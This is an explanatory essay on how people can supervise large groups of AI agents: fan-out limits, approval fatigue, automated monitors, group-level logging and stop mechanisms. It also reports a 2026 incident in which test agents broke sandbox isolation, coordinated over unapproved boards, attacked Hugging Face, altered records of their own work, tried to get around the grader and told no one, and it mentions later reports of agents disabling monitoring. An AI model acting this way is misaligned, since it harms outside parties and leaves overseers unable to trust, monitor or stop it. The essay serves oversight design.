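A reviewer can judge an agent's work after it is finished, but a supervisor has to notice trouble while the agent is still acting. Researchers who study robot operators have a formula for how many machines one person can manage in this way. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

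Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the person can attend to ten others before the first needs help again. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is therefore 11.

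A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. A robot that drives at half speed reaches its next obstacle later, which raises its neglect time, and therefore the fan-out, without making it more useful. Performance is also hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. Similarly, an agent can pass one test after another with an unsuitable design.

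### Why eleven is too many

The formula assumes that the agents need attention strictly one after another. If the 11 agents instead stop at random moments, and both times are averages, a standard queueing calculation gives 8.4 agents at work at any moment instead of ten. Each agent that stops waits about six and a half minutes before getting three minutes of help, even though the person is idle a sixth of the time.

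A supervisor also has to keep track of what each agent is doing and what it can do, so each interaction takes longer as the number of agents grows. If each of the other agents adds 12 seconds to an interaction, one person can manage seven agents instead of 11. False alarms also reduce the number, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the fan-out formula ignores them. If agents ask for help every 15 minutes but need it only half the time, one person can manage six.

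*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator believes it can. A nervous supervisor who checks every agent after ten minutes can handle only four, however reliable they are. An overconfident supervisor can handle many more, but faults go unnoticed for longer. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people manage.

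Coding agents often need attention much sooner than the agent in the example. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. If the user needs a minute to read the result and reply, the fan-out is below two. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, but a turn that long leaves the user far more to read.

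Without planners, a group of 30,000 agents would need about 2,700 supervisors on every shift. A person can direct more agents through planners, so eleven planners with 50 workers each would give one supervisor 550 workers. The supervisor would see only what the planners pass on. The formula doesn't cover this arrangement because, as *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) observes, the older models assume a person deals with one machine at a time.

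### What people do when an agent asks permission

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work that needs more correction. The figures can't show whether people interrupt at the moments that matter.

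Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

Later evidence suggests that step-by-step approval is weak even when people keep it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most requests are harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times (13.6%). They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands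 that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, in which a model reviews each tool call before it takes effect, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Requiring both the check and a person's approval would therefore have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone.

The testers were working on an unfamiliar project in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also defending its decision to make the check the default, and it doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands. Even so, the gap is large enough that routine approval looks unsafe. In a group with planners, an operator would probably do better to show people the plans. People seem to read those, although they may have rejected some as a matter of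 taste.

### Three thousand false alarms a day

An automated monitor doesn't tire, but it can easily produce more alarms than people can read. If 30,000 agents each take 100 actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of those 3 million actions raises 3,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy 31 people full time.

If 30 of the actions are harmful and the monitor catches 27, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and the reviewers may soon be as inattentive as the testers were after 50 requests. The estimate of 100 actions per agent per day may also be too low. If most of the billion-plus actions that Anthropic screened in August 2026 came from its 30,000 internal agents, each agent averaged about 1,000 a day.

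A second automatic check can filter the alarms before people see them. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about 30 false alarms and 24 real ones, few enough to read properly. It also dismisses three real cases, in addition to the three that the first monitor missed. Like a second reviewer, this check needs information that the first monitor didn't have, such as the agent's earlier actions.

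Reading that history for every action takes a lot of computing. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that takes less, in which rules select the actions that a language model examines. The model reads what the agent did beforehand and can block the action or shut the agent down. This used 69% fewer tokens than examining every action on a public benchmark, and over 80% fewer in two simulated multi-agent systems, where it still flagged every attack in the test. Because the model doesn't examine actions that the rules pass over, an operator should also send it a random sample of those.

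### Watching the group as a whole

Some harm can't be seen in any single action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a destructive command in pieces over three turns, where the danger appears only when someone puts the pieces together. Newer tests of monitors therefore score an agent's whole series of tool calls (*Agent Safety From Within*, 2026).

When several agents are involved, the complete record of each one may look harmless even if together they cause harm. Suppose an operator tells 200 agents to save storage space. One agent finds two copies of a backup, checks that the second exists and deletes the first. At the same moment, another agent checks that the first exists and deletes the second, so no backup is left even though both agents checked before deleting.

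In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this miscoordination, a failure between agents that have the same goal. They distinguish it from conflict, in which agents have different goals, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. They also warn that a group of agents can acquire dangerous goals or abilities that no member has alone.

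To catch the lost backup, a monitor has to sort the records by the item changed as well as by agent. It can then detect that two agents are about to delete the only two copies of a file, or that 40 agents have each looked up a different detail about one customer. The monitor also needs the agents' messages, and it has to keep its records for longer than any one agent runs.

Totals can reveal changes that are too small to see in one agent. Suppose 1,000 agents each contact an outside address twice a day on average. If the average rises to 2.2, nobody watching a single agent would notice. But the daily total rises from 2,000 to 2,200, while chance would normally move it by only about 45 if the agents acted independently. Real agents often work on related jobs, so their activity rises and falls together and the normal variation is larger. An operator needs a few weeks of records to measure it.

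The company that supplies the model is often badly placed to supervise groups of agents. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests to its public service belong to the same agent's session, so it can't use them to reconstruct a customer's group. The operator can see its own agents but not always their effects on others. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that passes infectious code to another company's agent, causing damage the first company would never see. They propose a reporting system that both agents and people could use, with a filter for spurious reports.

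### Making a group answerable

When something goes wrong, someone has to find out which agent did it, on whose behalf, and what else that agent set in motion. The person or company an agent acts for is called its principal. Five things make the answers possible:

| What the operator keeps | What it shows or limits |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each running agent | Which copy of the model acted |
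| The identifier of the agent that started it | Where a task came from and who else worked on it |
| The name of the principal | Who has to answer for the action |
| A log of every tool call, with its result and any approval | What happened and who allowed it |
| A budget that an agent shares with everything it starts | How far a mistake can spread |

Existing identifiers aren't enough to trace agents. Chan and colleagues explain that network addresses change and several users may share one. A login token works for only one service and doesn't connect an agent to the helpers it started. If an agent divided a harmful task among its helpers, an identifier naming their creator would let an investigator connect the parts.

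The principal's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers do with their customers' details. But a leak from any such register would show attackers which agents are worth attacking, and the loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering it in advance. Someone affected by the agent plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the model then searches its traffic for the canary to find the account using the agent. In tests on real agents whose operators weren't trying to hide, simple canaries worked almost every time. The method works only if the supplier cooperates and the agent is still active when someone plants the canary.

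The harness should write the log, not the agent, because an agent's own account may leave out its mistakes. Storage is seldom an obstacle. If each entry leaves out the full results and takes up two kilobytes, 3 million entries a day need six gigabytes.

Recording who started whom matters most when agents can start others. If one agent starts three helpers and each helper does the same, there are 9,841 agents after eight rounds. Separate budgets wouldn't limit this growth, because each new agent would get its own allowance. With a shared budget, helpers draw on what remains of their creator's allowance of money, tokens and time, and the harness blocks new agents once the first agent and all its descendants reach a maximum number.

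### A stop that reaches every descendant

On most operating systems, ending a program doesn't automatically end the other programs it has started. Similarly, if an operator stops a planner agent, its workers may keep running. Software that stops each worker on a list can also miss a helper that one of them starts just after the software reads the list.

A dependable stop therefore begins by closing the ways in which the group can grow or act:

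1. The harness refuses to start any new agent that descends from the one the operator wants to stop.
2. It refuses new tool calls from the whole family and cancels the family's credentials.
3. It finishes or reverses the actions already in progress.
4. It compares the agents still running with the record of who started whom until none are left.

A message to stop may not reach an agent on a machine that has lost its connection to the harness. If every agent must renew a permit once a minute and the tools reject expired permits, even that agent will lose access to the tools within a minute. The group of 30,000 agents, which takes about 35 actions a second, could still take around 2,100 actions in that minute. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, about 17 of the 2,100 actions would be irreversible.

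Cutting everything off at once can do damage too. If an agent moving money between two accounts stops after the first step, the money has left one account without reaching the other. For each kind of action, the operator should decide beforehand whether the harness will complete or reverse it if it is interrupted. A robot holding a heavy load, for example, should set it down before its power goes off. The harness also has to record each action before starting it, so that someone can find the unfinished ones later.

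Reversal has limits. Chan and colleagues note that a bank can void a payment but nobody can undo an injury from a robot. Easy reversal may also make developers and users less careful, because others bear the cost of cleaning up. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could pay for the cleanup through insurance that still leaves them to cover part of each loss.

An operator may also have to stop work beyond its own machines. If its agents have passed work to another company's agents, the operator can cancel the task but has to rely on that company to stop its side. Queued emails and scheduled jobs need cancelling too. An operator can find many of these gaps in a drill, by stopping a group of agents without warning while they are working and measuring how long it takes until their last action.

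### Agents that refuse but do not report

Agents would be easier to supervise if they reported problems themselves. Zarov and colleagues tested whether Avalon-M1-Mini, their model trained to work in teams, would do so. They ran three scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in its training.

In the first, agents could take control away from a committee of humans. None of the 2,400 agents did, although most considered it. After 50 steps of training, at least one agent in every run raised a concern with an independent inspector. From step 100 on, this happened in at most 7% of runs.

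The second scenario, modelled on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, put agents under pressure from others to join a cyberattack. Again, no agent took part. But the share of runs in which an agent told the human evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to 20% at step 100, and to zero in the last three tests. The share in which at least one agent considered telling anyone also fell, from almost every run up to step 180 to 70% at the end.

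In the third, a company asked engineers to sign a falsified safety report. At least 99% refused at every point. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to less than 40%, recovered to 68% at step 190 and ended at 53%. The change over the whole run wasn't statistically significant.

Zarov and colleagues suspect the training reward but say their experiments don't isolate the cause. The decline may not come from teamwork, since other researchers have seen reporting fall among single agents on complex tasks. Whatever the cause, an agent may refuse to take part in something harmful without telling anyone about it, so the monitor should look for refusals in the log instead of waiting for reports.

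### What laws and company rules require

The legal rules on AI mostly address a single system and the company that supplies or uses it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically and to let people oversee them and halt them safely. The Act doesn't say whether a planning agent with 1,000 worker agents is one system or 1,001. One system would need a stop that halts every agent, but if each agent counts as its own system, an operator could provide a separate stop for each and still be unable to halt the group in time.

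The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could be part of that notice. But 50 agents could each identify themselves as AI to the same customer without revealing that they work together.

Liability is also unclear. An agent isn't a legal person, so a court has to find a person or company behind it. Linking an agent to its principal can help prove who made a contract, but as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't settle how to divide the blame. If one operator runs all the agents, it is the obvious candidate, but when agents from five companies cause a loss together, each company may be able to show that its own agents did nothing unusual. Hammond and colleagues recommend work on liability for harm that no single system caused. They also recommend testing systems in groups, because developers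 test them in isolation, but neither recommendation is legally binding.

Company rules have a similar gap. When Anthropic's automated check blocks Claude Code three times in a row or 20 times in one session, the program goes back to asking a person. Those limits are sensible for one session, but 1,000 agents in separate sessions could run into a total of 19,000 blocks without any session reaching 20. The operator of a group needs to add its own limit on total blocks.

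Anthropic argues against legally requiring people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits when its agents run without interruption, but the results from its 1,053 testers support the argument. Even if people had to approve only the 0.8% of actions that can't be undone, the group of 30,000 agents would send them 24,000 requests a day, enough to keep 100 people busy at two minutes per request. A duty to monitor the group and be able to stop it would be more practical, though harder for a regulator to check.

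Third-party certificates could help regulators if the certifier checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

### The case for AI supervisors

The main argument for having AI systems supervise agents is that more supervisors can be added as the number of agents grows. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* compares today's training methods to a parent correcting a child and argues that this can't work for billions of agents. It proposes institutions with fixed roles instead. A courtroom can function whoever the judge is, because everyone knows what a judge may do. AI systems could likewise hold fixed roles and check one another. For instance, a labour department's system could audit a company's hiring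 software. People would still hold some of the roles.

A game that Zarov and colleagues ran gives this idea some support. Agents could keep their money or pay into a common fund. Without punishment, the average contribution fell from 81% at step 100 to 31% at step 150 and never fully recovered. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Enforcement worked better than trust here, but this was one simple game in which everyone could see the rules.

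AI supervisors can also fail together, since copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. Adding supervisors of supervisors doesn't solve this. Each higher level can examine fewer cases more carefully, but it never sees a harmful action that the level below approved.

People can check a sample of the actions that supervisors let through, but finding rare harm takes very large samples. Finding no harmful actions in a sample of 300 suggests a rate below 1%, which could still mean up to 30,000 harmful actions among 3 million. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 samples. As with reviewers, people can test supervisors with less checking by planting known dangerous actions. A hundred planted actions are enough to measure a catch rate near 90% to within about six percentage points, but only for dangers that somebody thought of in advance.

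A supervisor may also have the wrong incentives. If it earns the same reward as the team it watches, it gains nothing by stopping the team's work. Operators should therefore judge it separately, for example by how it handles the planted cases. A stronger monitor misses less but costs more to run, which creates another conflict. Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will provide as much oversight as society needs.

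An AI supervisor can block an action, but it can't compensate a victim or answer to a court. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For everything else, the operator needs a named person who can stop the agents at any hour. If an alarm that only a person can resolve goes unread for eight hours overnight, the 30,000 agents will take another million actions in that time.

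## When a group acts outside its instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test. Each agent had its own sandbox and was meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how the agents organised themselves. The three investigated for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report.

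| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training at OpenAI start using message boards that nobody approved |
| 4–6 July | Agents' traffic overloads a shared internal service; OpenAI investigates and replaces it, which erases their messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI starts the new tests |
| 8 July | An agent opens what becomes the main message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
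| 12 July | Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

### How the agents came to work together

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. Its creators estimate that this can't be done for 30% to 40% of the programs. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

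On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the grading program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent the next four days trying to get around the check they expected, and the attack was part of that effort.

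Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grading worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in this. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. During the same period, the agents got past their isolation and altered parts of the records of their own work, affecting about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined.

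### Organisers, successors and volunteers

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent over its notes and let the new agent take over the research. The new agent sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the new agent. Other agents organised the attack itself and assigned parts of it to members.

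The agents also invented rules for shared work that let them claim an item, put a hold on it or veto a change. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate with a copy looked up how long others had waited in similar cases, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky plan and went ahead when none arrived. After another agent accidentally posted under a teammate's name, several started signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

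Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them. The successor appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. Many volunteers also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer. When one agent tried to put off its experiment, another urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". A different agent still had a very large budget, but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

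An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little, so these cases are weaker evidence of selflessness than the wording suggests. Agents with more to lose sometimes backed out. One agent proposed a kind of experiment, then cancelled its own attempt minutes before handing in its work because it judged the risk to its score too high. Agents also routinely shared findings that were no use for their own tasks, and the investigators saw none leaving the common work to others, which is better evidence of a general tendency to help. OpenAI trains some of its models to cooperate, which may explain this, but the investigators didn't look into the training.

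### Twelve days before OpenAI knew

The activity behind the attack on Hugging Face started on 8 July, but OpenAI did not discover it until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert about unusual activity on 19 July led to the discovery. OpenAI has since admitted that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

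The overload on 4 July was probably the clearest of those signals. No single agent had caused it, so it reflected what the agents were doing together. OpenAI treated it as a security problem, repaired the weakness it found and restarted the tests. Less than a day after the first new agents started, some were communicating again.

Safeguards that deal with one agent at a time are poorly suited to detecting a group that acts outside its instructions. A sandbox keeps agents apart only if they can't pass messages through anything they share, and these agents all used the same internal service. As with the lost backup, each agent's requests could look harmless on their own.

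The agents' written reasoning was much more revealing. "We've found other agents!" one wrote on discovering the board. A monitor that read only a sample of this reasoning would have had a good chance of finding the group. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, then 6% joined the board, and a random sample of 50 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one member. With 60,000 agents and the same number of members, the chance would have been 64%. The monitor would have had to be another model, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

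OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show everything the models could do. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but the independent investigators had no mandate to assess the safeguards.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI and none did, and Zarov and colleagues later found the same failure to report in their simulated version. The agents asked each other for permission instead. One wanted to email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it.

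### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. Its plan also includes tighter limits on network access, regular security tests, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use, and a central team process for responding to incidents.

According to a lawsuit that California filed in November, an agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two hours until people stepped in. If that is right, detection had become much better since July, but OpenAI's ability to stop a run had not kept up. The complaint also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had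 been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What six days on site could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main board, and believe this covers a little over 90% of what the agents did there between 7 and 13 July. They couldn't find out why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, or whether the group would have reached its goal if those agents had continued. They also couldn't run the main model themselves.

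Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators also couldn't rule out that it misled them.

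Some of the most important questions were outside their assignment. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or what happened after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

### A warning, a prison or a badly designed test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has argued in a personal capacity that the incident is a major warning and might be the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical public example of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. She feels that, compared with those cases, this one was more than halfway to an AI takeover. In August, she also expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

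The incident was certainly a large step up in scale and cooperation, but there is no way to measure "halfway". The agents were trying to fool a grading program, not people, and most of the activity ended when their runs did. Cotra acknowledges that they made little effort to hide from people and thinks they could easily have hidden if they had tried, though nobody has tested this. Her forecast is more useful than the "halfway" claim because it can turn out to be wrong, and it comes due around the end of February 2027. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring is some evidence for her view, though being able to disable monitoring falls far short of being able to run a lasting secret operation.

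In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the safety researcher David Krueger compares the agents to prison inmates who can suddenly cooperate and contact allies outside because their guards have removed their handcuffs. The comparison explains well why several weak points are worse together than alone. But it implies that the agents were waiting to get out, whereas their transcripts show them trying to pass a test. It also overstates the importance of the missing handcuffs, because agents had been setting up boards in training since May. Krueger's organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

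He also compares the agents to a beehive, which may be better understood as one mind. This fits the fact that agents often understood messages with far too little context for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they were copies of the same model. But the agents also used vetoes, recruiters and signatures, which one mind wouldn't need.

A third view is that the test itself explains most of what happened. OpenAI gave persistent models a great deal of time, removed safeguards and set tasks that couldn't be done. Forlini reports that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. The scoring may also have encouraged agents to cheat when they couldn't solve a task. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report in Fortune, cites Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors, who point out that an agent caught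 cheating got the same fail as one that admitted defeat.

This is the best-supported explanation of why the agents started to cheat, but it explains less well why they spent days on other agents' problems. It is also only somewhat reassuring, because ordinary work includes impossible tasks too, and an operator often can't tell which they are.

California takes a similar view in its lawsuit. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given a flawed test environment and poor oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The state says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of them were successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out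 for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state could win its case and Cotra could also be right, because a foreseeable accident can still be a serious warning.

Attorney General Rob Bonta also complained of "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". The word "swarm" is open to the same objection, because it makes ordinary software sound alive and draws attention away from the people who ran it. CBS News defines a swarm as any group of AIs that work together on a shared goal, which would include agents handling hospital admissions. The agents' own talk of sacrifice and "permadeath" is poor evidence of an inner life, since language models learn such words from people's writing. It is more accurate to write that an agent ended its run to give others information. The incident is serious however it is described, because 700 programs attacked another company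 without anyone telling them to.

### What needed a group

A single capable agent would probably have shown much of the same behaviour. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes. In a later simulated cyber exercise, the model attacked systems outside its task to get the right answers. At Hugging Face, too, individual agents made the decisive discoveries.

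Having many agents made such discoveries much more likely, even without cooperation. Suppose each agent had a one-in-500 chance of finding a way in. A single agent would almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 would succeed is 91%. Communication sped up the spread of a discovery, so hundreds of agents could use it within hours of the first agent making it.

| Behaviour | Would one capable agent show it? | What the group added |
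|---|---|---|
| Cheating on an impossible task | Yes | Shared findings |
| Attacking an outside company | Probably | More chances to find a way in, and rapid spread |
| Continuing after a run ends | Only if a later agent finds its notes | A successor that was already running |
| Experiments that ruin the agent's own run | It would have little reason to | Others who could use the result |
| Joining because others have joined | No | The example of hundreds of agents |

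The last row may matter most to an operator. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. Another noted the same problem but carried on, partly because its "peers" were doing it, a kind of influence that testing one agent at a time can't measure. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined.

How much the group achieved by working together is less clear. Wijk and colleagues think it reached several intermediate goals that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. But the group never found a general way to fool the grading program in the period they studied, and they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Running the same test with actually isolated agents and the same total budget would give a better answer.
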